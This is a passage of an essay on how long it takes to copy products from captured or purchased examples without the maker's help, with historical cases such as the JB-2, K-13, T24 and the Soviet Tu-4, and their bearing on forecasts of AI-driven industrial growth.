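# How Fast Products Can Be Copied Without Their Makers' Help, and What That Implies for AI-Driven Production

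## What copying from a finished product involves

Artifact-only copying is the reproduction of a product from examples of it, without the maker's drawings, process documents or staff. Armies have copied captured weapons this way, firms have copied their competitors' goods, and governments have copied aircraft that nobody would sell them. It is one form of reverse engineering, which Samuelson and Scotchmer (2002), in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering*, define as extracting know-how or knowledge from a human-made artifact. Taking a radar apart to learn how to jam it is also reverse engineering, but artifact-only copying is more demanding because it must produce a supply of new units that do the original's job.

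The copying delay is the time from the decision to copy a product until some stated point of success. Historians of weapons and industry have long been interested in it, and it now also bears on arguments about artificial intelligence. Some forecasters expect an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth of physical output once AI and robots can build more machines and robots. The essay *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that automated factories would take about a year to replicate themselves. If such a buildout had to work out how to make existing products from finished examples, past copying delays would be some guide to how long it would take before production could start.

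### Kinds of access

Copying times mean little unless we know what the copier had to work with. *Buy, Build, or Steal* (Saunders and Wiseman 2011), a study of Chinese military aviation, treats purchase, domestic development and espionage as the basic ways a country can acquire advanced aircraft, and reverse engineering and joint production as combinations of these.

Licensed production means making another firm's product with its permission, usually with documents, tooling or training. At the low end, the buyer assembles knock-down kits of finished parts and may learn little about how to make the parts. At the high end, as Saunders and Wiseman describe it, the seller provides blueprints, machines and enough technical assistance for the buyer to build complete aircraft from scratch. Japanese and South Korean firms used "know-how" contracts of this second kind during their decades of catching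 up. According to Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019), in *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, the contracts gave them blueprints, exchanges of personnel and access to manufacturing capabilities. Because the licensee gets this help, a quick result under such a contract is not evidence of how fast a firm could copy from the finished product alone.

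Spies can steal the documents. The time this saves is hard to estimate, but Cheung and colleagues report that the US Central Intelligence Agency judged in 1985 that stolen Western technology could shorten Soviet weapons research by up to two years for projects at an advanced stage and up to five for those at an early one. Those figures cover hardware and documents together. Stolen documents also tend to be incomplete, and Saunders and Wiseman caution that a country with a blueprint may still fail to reproduce the design.

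Independent designers start from the same requirement as the original's makers but use nothing from the original except, perhaps, the knowledge that such a product is possible. Their result can look like a copy because engineers facing similar demands tend towards similar shapes. Unlike a copier who insists on fidelity, they can choose materials and methods they have already mastered.

The US Department of Defense's *Reverse Engineering Handbook* (2006) describes a nearly pure case of copying from the artifact alone. The Army wrote it for buyers who depend on a single supplier for a spare part and want a second supplier. For legal reasons, the engineers who examine the part may not see proprietary data or visit the manufacturer's plant, and their organisation may not employ anyone who recently worked there. They have some advantages over a wartime copier, since they can consult public documents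 and ask the part's users what it is for. Even so, the Army wants its staff to exhaust every other way of getting the data before they reverse engineer a part.

### What a single part does not show

The data needed to make a product is called a technical data package. It includes drawings, tolerances, material specifications, process instructions and test requirements. NIST's *MIL STD 31000 TDPs in Acquisition* (2024), a briefing from the US standards institute on the military's rules for such packages, defines one as "the authoritative technical definition of an item". Under the Department of Defense's standard for the fullest grade of drawings, a competent manufacturer should be able to make interchangeable items from them without further design work or going back to the original designer.

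Suppose a copier has a steel shaft about as long as a hand, with a seat for a ball bearing at one end and a screw thread at the other. Anyone with a micrometer can get its dimensions in an hour or two, but they don't show how much variation the designer allowed. If the bearing seat measures 20.01 millimetres across, the allowed range could be 20.00 to 20.02 or 19.95 to 20.05. If the copier guesses too wide a range, some copies will sit loose in their bearings. If the guess is too narrow, the copier will scrap good shafts and pay for unnecessary precision. The Department of Defense therefore advises measuring at least two examples, preferably new ones, because wear hides the original size. Two shafts from the same production lot are still poor evidence, because they may be nearly identical and share the same defect.

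Chemical analysis of a sample will identify the alloy but not the heat treatment, the heating and cooling that gave the steel its hardness. To study the treatment, the engineers cut across the shaft, which destroys it, and examine the grain of the metal and the depth of the hardened layer. This shows them only the result of the treatment. They must infer the furnace temperature, how long the steel was held at it and the rate of cooling, then confirm these by trial.

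The order of operations is even harder to work out from the finished part. Hardening tends to distort steel, so shops often cut the shaft slightly oversize, harden it, and then grind the bearing seat to its final diameter. The grinding removes most traces of the earlier steps. A copier who grinds before hardening can follow every dimension on the drawing and still end up with a bent shaft.

The copier also lacks the designer's reasons for each choice. A small conical hole in the end of the shaft may do nothing in service and exist only because the lathe held the part there. The Department of Defense tells its engineers to suspect a manufacturing purpose behind such features and to mark them as optional. Other odd features are riskier to leave out. A bearing seat that departs from the bearing maker's recommended fit may be a mistake or may be deliberate, and manufacturers sometimes cut a non-standard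 thread to hinder copying. For electrical items, the advice is to reproduce the length of a wire even where it looks excessive, because shortening it could change how the circuit behaves. The copier must therefore either reproduce everything, errors included, or accept some risk with each simplification.

### Four phases and three milestones

Copying the shaft involves, on a small scale, the four phases of a copying project. In the geometry phase, the copier measures the parts and turns the measurements into drawings or computer models. In the materials phase, the copier finds out what each part is made of and secures a supply of that material or a substitute. In the process phase, the copier works out how the maker produced the parts and builds the tooling and skills to produce them consistently. In the qualification phase, the copy is tested until its user or a regulator accepts it.

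These phases overlap, and later ones can send work back to earlier ones. If a substitute alloy is weaker, the part may need to be thicker, which means revising its geometry. A failed test can require changes to the work of any earlier phase. The Department of Defense has its engineers begin planning tests before they take the item apart. It also deliberately sends the prototype to an outside manufacturer, whose success or failure shows whether the new data package is complete.

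The same handbook has a cost guide that gives a rough idea of how the hours are spent on one small item. Most of the guide's figures come from a trial programme in 1985–1987.

| Task | Mechanical item (hours) | Electronic item (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring dimensions | 2 | 4 |
| Preparing full production drawings | 16 | 16 |
| Validating or developing test procedures | 40 | 120 |
| All listed tasks | about 134 | 255 |

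Instant measurement and drawing would save 18 of the 134 hours on the mechanical item. Their true share of the work is probably smaller, since the guide counts laboratory analysis of materials, special tooling and the manufacture of prototypes as separate costs outside these hours. These proportions can't safely be applied to a bomber or a jet engine, but they suggest that measurement and drawing, which most people picture when they think of copying, can be a minor part of the job.

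A copying delay can be measured to any of three milestones: the first working copy, acceptance by the user or regulator, or volume production. The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber, has a different delay for each. Delays for different products are comparable only when measured to the same milestone, and popular accounts of fast copying often leave out which one they use.

### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

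Even a complete data package can leave out some of the maker's tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have in practice but have not written down, and in some cases could not. The best-known study of tacit knowledge in building a device is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974). The sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device in 1970. It was not large, and the equipment cost only £500 to £2,000. Someone who had already built the simpler version could put together another in a few days.

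In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser. He interviewed their members, and later members of the North American laboratories where the technique originated. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it work, and gave up. In a later interview, Fetz and Collins again observe that the people with working lasers had spent time with others who had one, while those whose lasers did not work had not.

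Often the experts could not have told their visitors what mattered, because they did not know. One experienced builder noticed that another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which everyone had thought insignificant. The precision of the electrodes, by contrast, mattered less than people thought. The source laboratory supplied equations for their curved profile and left the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one British laboratory found impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both versions worked. Collins estimates that not knowing this wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

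The study is strong evidence that documents can be insufficient, but weaker evidence that personal contact is indispensable. The sample was small, and the device was so new that even the laboratories teaching others to build it did not fully understand it. One developer told Collins that he had four mutually contradictory theories of how it worked. Several scientists also admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but deliberately volunteered nothing more. Collins accepts that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without even reading about it. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians with the more complicated version.

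*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) distinguishes knowledge that experts deliberately conceal from four other kinds that pass through personal contact. The expert and the learner may focus on different variables, so neither mentions the one that matters. The learner has to see or feel some things firsthand. Some habits matter even though no one has noticed them, and people have some abilities, like speaking grammatically, without knowing how they do it. Collins studied a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal rings when struck, which Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat. A Glasgow group succeeded in 1999 after exchanging visits with the Moscow team. Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. Western scientists had also doubted the result, which discouraged them from continuing to try.

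A copier who has only the finished product is better off in that respect, because having a working product shows that the thing can be done. A physicist who had struggled with a different laser told Collins, "Once you know it will go you can do it." The copier can also test a copy against the original, component by component. But on their visits, the laser builders closely examined a working device with its owner standing by and still missed elements that turned out to be crucial.

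Tacit knowledge eventually becomes explicit or widely available. Scientists come to understand what they were doing and write it down, the skill spreads to most people in the trade, or a manufacturer builds it into ready-to-use equipment. A copier may therefore be able to buy a process that it could not have reproduced in an earlier decade.

### Absorptive capacity

How much of this a copier has to discover depends on what it can already do. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and use it commercially, and they argue that this ability depends largely on prior related knowledge. For instance, students who had learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Firms build the capacity through their own research and as a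 by-product of manufacturing, and a firm that neglects a field early on may find it very hard to enter later.

Cheung and colleagues apply the idea to a whole country's defence industry and distinguish the ability to acquire and understand foreign technology from the ability to turn it into output. For copying physical products, the idea must also cover suppliers and equipment. A gearbox factory that receives the steel shaft already has grinders, a furnace and a steel supplier, so it can copy the shaft much faster than a workshop that has never hardened steel. A copying delay therefore depends on both the product and the copier, and applying the figure to a different copier needs some justification.

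### A delay is not a limit on growth

The copying delay determines when a producer can start a production ramp, the growth of output from the first units to large volume. How fast output grows after that depends instead on machines, materials, energy and labour, and on how quickly the producer can add more of them.

Some arithmetic makes the difference plain. Let T be the copying delay, measured to the point at which the ramp can begin, and let d be the doubling time of output after that. If the ramp starts from an output of Q₀, then at any later time t after the decision to copy, output is

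Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^((t − T)/d).

Changing T shifts the whole output curve earlier or later without changing its steepness. If the delay is two years and output doubles every year, the copier always has a quarter of the output of an otherwise identical producer who had the full data package from the start. If output doubles every three months, the copier has 1/256 of that producer's output on any given date. In both cases, the copier reaches each level of output exactly two years after the other producer.

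In real projects, the engineering work and the production ramp are not entirely separate. A copier can speed the early ramp by putting up factory buildings and ordering machine tools while the engineers are still working, but a poorly understood process produces scrap, which slows the ramp. A delay measured to volume production already includes part of the ramp, so adding a separate allowance for the ramp counts that part twice.

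History can therefore bound only the time a copier would need, without the maker's help, before it could begin to expand production of a particular product. Past figures may overstate even that time. Many copiers lacked engineers and draughtsmen, which AI might supply in large numbers, and some lacked alloys or machine tools that are now widely sold. Some spent months waiting for money or a ministry's decision. Others had orders to match the original closely when a looser equivalent would have worked.

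The figures may also understate how long copying takes, because people write histories of the copies that worked, and abandoned attempts leave fewer records. Some copies that seem to have been made from the product alone also relied on stolen documents or an earlier licence. Successful copiers also tended to have workers with years of experience in a related trade. An AI system that had learned mainly from written material would start with far more knowledge of the literature than any of them but much less hands-on experience, at least until it had machines to practise on.

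## Simple weapons copied from captured examples

In the summer of 1944, American engineers fired a copy of the German V-1's jet engine 19 days after the parts reached them. The V-1 was a pilotless flying bomb that Germany had begun launching at London that June. The American copy of the whole weapon was called the JB-2. *JB-2* (Quigg, 2014) traces its history through military archives in enough detail to date most of the steps.

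### The JB-2

The V-1 was about as easy to copy as a jet-powered weapon could be. The Germans built it largely from cheap, low-carbon sheet steel. Its engine burned ordinary petrol and had to last only one flight of about half an hour. After watching the bombs pass over the house where he was staying, Hartley Rowe, an engineer advising General Eisenhower, wrote to Washington on 30 June that copying them was a job "for a clever sheet metal worker and not an airplane designer".

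Just over a ton of salvaged parts reached Wright Field, the Army Air Forces' technical centre in Ohio, on 13 July. Engineers there began building 13 copies and fired the first engine, which still contained some German components, on 1 August. The first JB-2 was launched in Florida on 12 October, 91 days after the parts arrived. It flew for 40 seconds and fell into the sea. On 9 December a JB-2 flew 50 miles to its preset range and dived, as a V-1 was supposed to do. Producing a working copy therefore took about three weeks, three months or five months, depending on whether "working" means that the engine fired, the missile launched or it flew to its preset range and dived.

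Some of the geometry phase had probably happened before 13 July. British intelligence had received photographs of a crashed V-1 from the Danish resistance the previous summer, and the adviser who escorted the parts to Ohio also brought plans for building a duplicate. The Americans also had more than one V-1 to measure. Wright Field prepared drawings from the remains of several, according to *Republic/Ford JB-2 Loon (V-1 Buzz Bomb)* by the National Museum of the United States Air Force.

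Production followed quickly. Republic Aviation won the contract for the airframe, but its plant was busy with fighter planes, so it passed most of the work to Willys-Overland, the car company that made the Jeep. Willys said in a December press release that production was under way 60 days after it received the contract. This is a company's boast, but it is plausible because Parsch (2003), in *Willys-Overland JB-2/KGW/KUW/LTV-A-1/LTV-N-2 Loon*, dates Republic's own contract to October, and an Army progress report from December listed 75 finished missiles. The museum dates the first deliveries to January 1945 and puts total production at 1,000. Quigg's total of 1,382, based on production records, is better documented.

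In January 1945 the head of the Army Air Forces, General Arnold, raised the order to 75,000 missiles, although 15 of the first 24 test launches had failed by about that time. The War Department cut the order to 10,000 after planners calculated that the programme would cost over a billion dollars and use up to a quarter of the shipping bound for Europe. Production ended with the war. The final total is therefore a poor measure of how many missiles the factories could have made.

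The engineers had a good copy of the missile within weeks, but most of the early failures came from the launcher, which they had not been able to copy. A V-1 could not take off under its own power, so the Germans launched it with a catapult. The wreckage from England didn't include one, and the engineers had to invent their own launch equipment. By the time Allied troops captured a launch site in September, the Army Air Forces had already committed to rocket boosters. American industry also lacked the plants to make enough of the chemicals that powered the German catapult. Launch problems caused ten of the first 17 flights to crash. Some boosters exploded, and several missiles were wrecked by collisions with their own launch carts.

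Northrop's JB-1, a new flying bomb design begun before the JB-2 project, fared much worse. Its engines produced half the thrust the Army had asked for, and the only JB-1 launched crashed after five seconds. The Army Air Forces started ten jet-bomb projects during the war, and only the JB-2, the copy, reached production.

Even so, copying saved less time than this comparison suggests, because the Germans had developed the V-1 quickly. Their air force approved it in June 1942, when an engine was already available, and made the first powered flight that December. Reaching that stage took them about six months, compared with three for the Americans. Copying saved more time after that, because the Germans needed another 18 months to test the weapon and build launch sites before they could attack London.

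### The K-13

The Soviet Union took longer to copy a guided missile. On 28 September 1958, during fighting over the Taiwan Strait, a Taiwanese pilot fired an American Sidewinder, a small heat-seeking missile, at a Chinese MiG-17. The missile lodged in the aircraft without exploding, and its pilot landed with it. After some persuasion, China gave a captured Sidewinder to the Soviet Union, whose engineers copied it as the K-13.

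The K-13 entered limited service in 1960, roughly two years after the capture. An improved version, the first that Soviet factories made in large numbers, followed in 1962, roughly four years after the capture. The engineers had less time than these figures suggest because they did not get the captured missile immediately. They copied it so closely that when Western forces later captured some K-13s, they found that they could swap parts between the K-13 and the original and either combination would work. The mass-produced version had a heat-seeking head that took about 22 seconds to settle, a long time in air combat, but the Soviet air force accepted it anyway.

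Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, later chief engineer of the design bureau responsible, compared the Sidewinder to a university course in building missiles. The bureau's engineers evidently learned principles from it as well as dimensions. They may also have had the plans, which Ron Westrum, who wrote a history of the Sidewinder, says came from the Swedish colonel Stig Wennerström, a Soviet spy. Wennerström did leak information about the missile, but the known Soviet accounts mention only the example from China. If Westrum is right, the K-13 was not copied from a physical example alone, and two years is too short an estimate for copying that way.

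China then made its own version, the PL-2. Moscow agreed to supply the technology in 1962 as part of a fighter deal, and China completed tests of locally built missiles in 1967. Soviet engineers had needed less than half that time without the maker's help. Relations between the two countries were collapsing, so China may not have received all the help it expected. But the gap is consistent with the copier's existing industry mattering more than the information it receives.

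### Why the T24 failed

The American copy of the MG 42 machine gun should have been an easy case. American troops first met the gun, which fired about 1,200 rounds a minute, in Tunisia. *The New German Machine Gun*, an article in the wartime American intelligence bulletin *Tactical and Technical Trends*, reported that the gun's makers had used stamping and welding to speed up production and reduce the cost. By February 1943 US ordnance officers had tested a captured example and written their first report. According to the firearms writer Iannamico, they routinely measured, weighed and photographed every component of a captured gun, down to the smallest spring.

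According to Forgotten Weapons, a website on historical firearms, the War Department asked Saginaw Steering Gear, a division of General Motors, to build two prototype copies in the American .30-06 calibre. Saginaw was already making machine guns for the Army. It called the copy the T24, and the Army tested both prototypes at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland in January and February 1944.

One gun fired a single round and failed to eject the empty case, and the same thing happened when the testers tried again. The other gun fired 1,583 rounds with 51 malfunctions, or about one every 31 rounds. The testers replaced and altered parts, but the malfunctions continued, and they stopped firing in February. In March the Army concluded that the design needed more development before it was worth putting through the standard test for light machine guns, but nobody did that work before the war ended.

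The main cause was that the American cartridge was about 6 millimetres longer than the German one, and Saginaw had not changed the gun's dimensions to fit it. The two cartridges were about equally powerful, although some accounts blame the power of the American round. Saginaw had also fitted a heavier bolt, which slowed the gun to about 614 rounds a minute, as the Army wanted. But this was another change to a mechanism that the Germans had balanced around their own cartridge and bolt.

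Of the four phases, the error belongs to geometry. The measurements were probably accurate, but the drawings made from them used a dimension that suited the German cartridge and not the American one. There is no sign that Saginaw chose the wrong steel or could not make the parts. A strict copy using German ammunition would have avoided the problem, and Yugoslavia later produced one, the M53, for its own army. For the Americans, such a copy would have meant supplying a second kind of rifle-calibre ammunition to the front.

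Japan had more cooperation but made less progress. American Rifleman's *Hitler's Buzz Saw* (2025) quotes a 1945 American intelligence survey that found the German army had been willing to grant Japan the right to make the MG 42. Japanese officers in Berlin obtained an outline of the manufacturing methods in June 1943. The survey found no evidence of a signed contract, and Japan never produced the gun.

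### Copies and borrowed ideas

Writers often describe weapons as copies when their designers took only an idea from the original. In January 1945 an American infantry observer, Colonel Albert Wing, recommended a new machine gun made from stampings, based on the German one "if necessary". American Rifleman notes that the later American M60 and Belgian FN MAG both show the influence of the German MG 42. The M60 entered service in the late 1950s, but the gap of more than a decade shouldn't be counted as a copying delay, because the M60's designers were trying to build a different gun.

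The German Panzerschreck, a shoulder-fired anti-tank rocket launcher, is a less clear-cut example. Germany developed it after capturing American bazookas around the winter of 1942–43. Accounts differ on whether the first bazooka was captured in Tunisia or from Soviet troops whom the Americans had supplied. The Panzerschreck was in production by the autumn of 1943, and Germany made nearly 300,000 of them. But it fired an 88-millimetre rocket adapted from another German weapon, while the bazooka fired a 60-millimetre one. The Germans had seen that such a launcher worked and built their own around parts they already knew how to make, which was probably faster than copying the bazooka exactly.

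Britain and the United States both copied the jerrycan, the German army's 20-litre steel fuel can. British troops captured examples in Norway in 1940 and later in North Africa, and British factories eventually copied the can closely. The Americans had received an example by 1940 through an engineer who had brought it out of Germany. They kept the size, shape and handles but changed the seams and the closure. These changes made their version more likely to leak and harder to pour from, just as changes to the original design had caused the T24's problems.

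British-made cans reached North Africa in large numbers only in early 1943, more than two years after the first captures. The engineering for a pressed steel can is very unlikely to have taken nearly that long. Most of the time must have gone on recognising that the can was worth copying, then on tooling and orders. The delay would be much shorter if counted from the decision to copy, but that decision is harder to date than the capture.

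| Product | Original captured | First working example | Volume production | Number built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JB-2 (copy) | June–July 1944 | Engine August 1944; flight October 1944 | Around January 1945 | About 1,380 |
| K-13 (copy) | September 1958 | In limited service by 1960 | 1962 | No reliable total |
| Jerrycan (British copy, American variant) | 1940 | Uncertain | By early 1943 in Britain | Some 20 million, both types |
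| Panzerschreck (new design) | Winter 1942–43 | 1943 | Autumn 1943 | Nearly 300,000 |
| T24 (failed copy) | By February 1943 | None | None | 2 |

### What made the fast cases fast

In the fast cases, the copier already had most of the absorptive capacity it needed, including suitable factories. Willys-Overland had spent years shaping sheet steel into vehicles and had room for the work when Republic did not. If every suitable factory had been as full as Republic's, the missiles would have come late, even though the engineers at Wright Field could have finished their work just as quickly.

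Copiers could skip most of the next phase because the materials were ordinary. They didn't have to develop an alloy for the V-1's body or for a fuel can, and steel was plentiful even in wartime. The shortage of chemicals for the V-1's catapult shows how much the availability of materials mattered.

A capable manufacturer and a design meant for cheap production were not enough to make a copy succeed. The T24 had both, yet it failed because a machine gun has to repeat the same cycle thousands of times with very little tolerance for error. The JB-2 had to work only once, and even a missile that flew properly could be expected to land only within about eight miles of its target. Small faults in the copy therefore hardly mattered to a user who planned to fire it at cities. The same tolerance for small faults helped some of the states that have copied missiles and drones since 1980, but it would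 not help anyone seeking formal approval for a copied aircraft part.

The United States never used the JB-2 in combat, so it never learned how many failures would have been acceptable there. The Navy kept launching its own version until 1953, by which time the missiles were old, and found that about 56 per cent of them worked.

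## How the Soviet Union copied the B-29 bomber

The B-29 Superfortress was far harder to copy than a flying bomb. It carried its crew in pressurised compartments, its gunners aimed by remote control, and turbochargers fed its engines air at high altitude. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) puts the cost of the American programme at about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project cost. Soviet engineers flew their copy, the Tu-4, 23 months after the government ordered it. The air force accepted the first one 34 months after the order, and factories did not deliver the bomber in quantity until 1949.

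### From the landings to regular service

The United States refused Soviet requests for B-29s under Lend-Lease, its wartime aid programme, but four arrived by accident in 1944. The first, *Ramp Tramp*, landed at Vladivostok on 29 July while returning from a raid on Manchuria, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*. *Tupolev* (Duffy and Kandalov, 1996), a history co-written by a former deputy head of Tupolev's design bureau, dates this landing three weeks earlier. A second B-29 crashed in August, and two more landed safely on 11 and 21 November. The Soviet Union was still at peace with Japan and did not want to provoke it, so it interned the crews before quietly letting them leave through Iran, but it kept the aircraft.

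Navy test pilots began flying *Ramp Tramp* in January 1945. Their leader, Semyon Reidel, knew English. He and his technicians relabelled the switches with the help of a dictionary and studied several manuals they had found aboard. The flight tests went on until June or July.

The order to copy the bomber came on 6 June, according to *История отечественной авиапромышленности* (Засыпкин, Костырченко and colleagues, 2011), an archive-based history of Russian aircraft production. The job went to the design bureau of Andrei Tupolev, who had built the country's largest aircraft. Two weeks later the aircraft production ministry issued detailed instructions calling for a first aircraft by June 1946. Stalin allowed two years for the whole programme and, according to Duffy and Kandalov, wanted the bombers to appear in the air parade of August 1947. Tupolev told him that a copy would take at least three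 years.

| Date | Event | Time since previous event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July 1944 | First B-29 lands | – | 10 months before |
| 9 January 1945 | First Soviet test flight of a B-29 | 5 months | 5 months before |
| 6 June 1945 | Government orders the copy | 5 months | – |
| April 1946 | Kazan factory receives production drawings | 10 months | 10 months |
| 28 February 1947 | First Tu-4 leaves the factory | 10–11 months | 21 months |
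| 19 May 1947 | First flight | 80 days | 23 months |
| 31 March 1948 | Air force accepts the first aircraft | 10 months | 34 months |
| During 1949 | Factories deliver 161 aircraft | 9–21 months | 43–55 months |

The dates for the drawings and the first finished aircraft come from Nuclear Companion, a website on the history of nuclear weapons.

On 3 August 1947 three Tu-4s flew over the Moscow parade. Western observers took them for the three missing B-29s until a fourth aircraft followed, a passenger version called the Tu-70. The display made the programme look further along than it was, because the Tu-70 had the wings, engines and tail of a real B-29 and the Tu-4s were not yet fit for service. Засыпкин and colleagues describe the first Tu-4 as essentially an experimental machine. Its engines had a working life of 25 hours, and much of its equipment was missing. The Kazan factory spent most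 of the next year waiting for components from other plants and raising engine life to 200 hours. By the time the air force accepted one aircraft, 59 others that had not passed inspection stood on the factory's airfield.

The first 20 aircraft went into a test programme that lasted about two years, according to Military Review's *The first Soviet strategic bomber Tu-4*. The Federation of American Scientists' reference page *Tu-4 BULL* also reports that flight tests continued through 1949. Duffy and Kandalov call the testing speedy and largely trouble-free, but that is hard to reconcile with the 59 parked bombers or with what happened to the test crews. Propellers ran out of control and landing gear failed to extend. During one engine fire, nine of the eleven men aboard parachuted out before the fire died and the pilot landed safely.

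Unfinished aircraft were still accumulating at Kazan in 1949. The CIA's *Production of TU-4 Aircraft at Aircraft Plant No. 22 in Kazan* (1952) includes an informant's account of workers fitting engines and guns outdoors. The agency's analysts suspected a shortage of parts. The informant also saw about 70 Tu-4s on the field. The factory delivered only 120 in all of 1949, an average of ten a month, but the analysts took the 70 to be roughly one month's output.

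Output grew quickly once the aircraft worked and the parts arrived. The factories delivered 17 bombers in 1948, 161 in 1949, 312 in 1950 and 421 in 1951, as two more plants joined the one in Kazan. These figures are from Nuclear Companion, which reproduces numbers that the aviation writer Nikolay Yakubovich took from the Russian state economic archive. Yakubovich's total is 1,296, and Засыпкин and colleagues give 1,295. Duffy and Kandalov and most popular accounts give 847, but the archival total is better documented. The lower number may have begun as a count of aircraft in service, since Smithsonian magazine mentions archival records of a fleet of 845 during the Korean War.

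### Taking the aircraft apart

Tupolev's engineers used each of the three intact B-29s differently. They dismantled the *General H. H. Arnold Special* in a Moscow hangar, kept the *Ding How* on the ground as a reference, and left *Ramp Tramp* flying so that crews could train on it and measure its performance. Some extra parts came from the B-29 that had crashed.

Tupolev first inspected the *Arnold Special* on the night of 10 July 1945, 34 days after the order. His teams then took the bomber apart in the reverse of Boeing's assembly sequence. They measured, weighed, photographed and described each part and analysed its composition, then assigned it to a design team or factory to reproduce. Meanwhile, national institutes studied the materials, engines, aerodynamics and equipment.

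When a factory sent back its version, Tupolev's staff put it next to the American original and compared weights and test results. Duffy and Kandalov say the staff very often decided that the factory had to do better, and quickly.

CBS News' *'Piece By Piece'*, a 2001 report on research by the Smithsonian curator Von Hardesty, says 900 factories and research institutes took part in the copying. Засыпкин and colleagues say more than 500. The two counts may include different levels of supplier.

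The often-repeated figure of 105,000 is the number of parts, but Warfare History Network and others give it as the number of drawings the project produced, probably by mistake. According to the CBS report, which was based on agency stories from the day the research came out, engineers measured and photographed about 105,000 parts and produced 40,000 detailed drawings. Hardesty's own article in Smithsonian magazine gives the same two figures and adds that a thousand draughtsmen made the drawings.

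The parts had to be examined and analysed before they could be drawn, and many drawings must have gone through several versions as factories reported what they could make. This would help explain why the draughtsmen averaged only forty drawings each in ten months.

The Kazan factory began preparing to build the aircraft before it had the drawings. It sent 106 people to work alongside Tupolev's bureau in Moscow, and at the peak 675 engineers were designing its tooling and production methods. The factory set up three new workshops, moved 2,200 pieces of equipment and installed another 400. One of the new workshops made full-size templates for cutting and shaping sheet metal, a technique Soviet industry had adopted in the late 1930s to build the American DC-3 airliner under licence. The Tu-4's builders therefore gained some of their absorptive capacity from an earlier project in which the original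 maker had cooperated.

### Inches and millimetres

The B-29's standard aluminium skin was 1/16 of an inch thick, or 1.5875 millimetres. No Soviet plant would agree to roll sheet to that thickness because none had the rollers or measuring tools, according to Military Review. The engineers proposed rounding down to 1.5 mm, but strength specialists objected. They also proposed rounding up to 1.6 mm, but aerodynamics specialists complained that the extra weight would reduce speed and range.

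The arithmetic supports the first objection better than the second. Sheet 1.5 mm thick is 5.5 per cent thinner than the original, so it can bear 5.5 per cent less load when pulled. Aircraft skin must also resist buckling when squeezed, and the load at which a flat panel buckles rises with the cube of its thickness:

(1.5 ÷ 1.5875)³ ≈ 0.84.

The thinner panel would buckle at a load about 16 per cent lower. A 1.6 mm skin would have been less than 1 per cent heavier, which seems too little to complain about. The complaint makes more sense if the next thickness that Soviet mills regularly rolled was 1.8 mm, the thickest sheet the engineers ended up using, because that would have made the skin 13 per cent heavier.

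The Soviet engineers eventually worked out how strong each piece of skin had to be and chose a Soviet sheet for it, between 0.8 and 1.8 mm thick, instead of looking for a single equivalent thickness. They could measure a panel's thickness on the *Arnold Special* but not the load Boeing had expected it to carry, so they had to redo part of the original stress analysis. By some accounts, they also accepted smaller safety margins than Soviet rules normally required. The finished bomber weighed only about one per cent more than a B-29.

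Soviet electrical wire didn't match the American sizes either, but this time the engineers kept the American sizes. The nearest larger Soviet wires would have made the electrical system 8 to 10 per cent heavier, and the nearest smaller ones would have lost too much voltage. After a long debate, the cable makers agreed to produce the wire. Duffy and Kandalov write that some Soviet trades kept using inches for more than 20 years. This mixture of methods probably explains why later accounts conflict. Smithsonian magazine reports that Tupolev decided against converting to metric, while Air & Space Forces Magazine describes draughtsmen converting the measurements on every drawing.

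### Equipment and synthetic materials

Засыпкин and colleagues name the equipment inside the aircraft as the main reason the programme fell behind, although the sheet metal is the best-known difficulty. Making the equipment took 20 times as much labour as making the instruments of the Pe-8, the Soviet Union's own wartime four-engined bomber.

The hardest item to copy was the system for aiming the guns. A pressurised cabin can't have large openings for guns, so Boeing mounted them in five turrets outside it, and a gunner could control several turrets at once. He might be 30 metres from a gun while shooting at a fighter 300 metres away. If the gun pointed in the same direction as his sight, the bullets could pass 30 metres wide of the target. Analogue computers from General Electric calculated the correction and adjusted the guns. Western experts thought Soviet industry couldn't reproduce the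 system, but the engineer I. I. Toropov did, which amazed even Tupolev.

The planners hoped to buy some of the parts and materials in the United States: radar sets, propellers, wheels, bearings, spark plugs, 60 kinds of instrument, 300 tonnes of rubber and 35 tonnes of stainless steel. But Soviet-American relations were getting worse, and the Americans set conditions that Moscow could not meet. Soviet factories then had to learn to make these items, many of them from scratch. Tyres were an exception, since Soviet agents obtained them on the Western market for war surplus, according to Smithsonian magazine. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, an article from Canada's national science museums, also mentions a Soviet attempt to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brakes in 1946.

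Chemists could find out what the plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants contained, but the Soviet chemical industry still needed processes and plants to produce them. Even thin wire with reliable insulation took a special effort. Only one of the three intact aircraft had a wing de-icing system for the engineers to copy. Duffy and Kandalov say that the project had solved these problems by summer 1946. They must mean that acceptable samples existed by then, since Kazan was still waiting for equipment in early 1948.

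### What the engineers left out

The ministry ordered a copy exact to the smallest detail, with some listed exceptions. The Tu-4 would have Soviet engines, guns and batteries, and a Soviet radio device for identifying friendly aircraft, because the American one would have been useless. The B-29's communications radio was out of date, so the Tu-4 would use a better American set that the Soviet Union had already received in bombers supplied under Lend-Lease.

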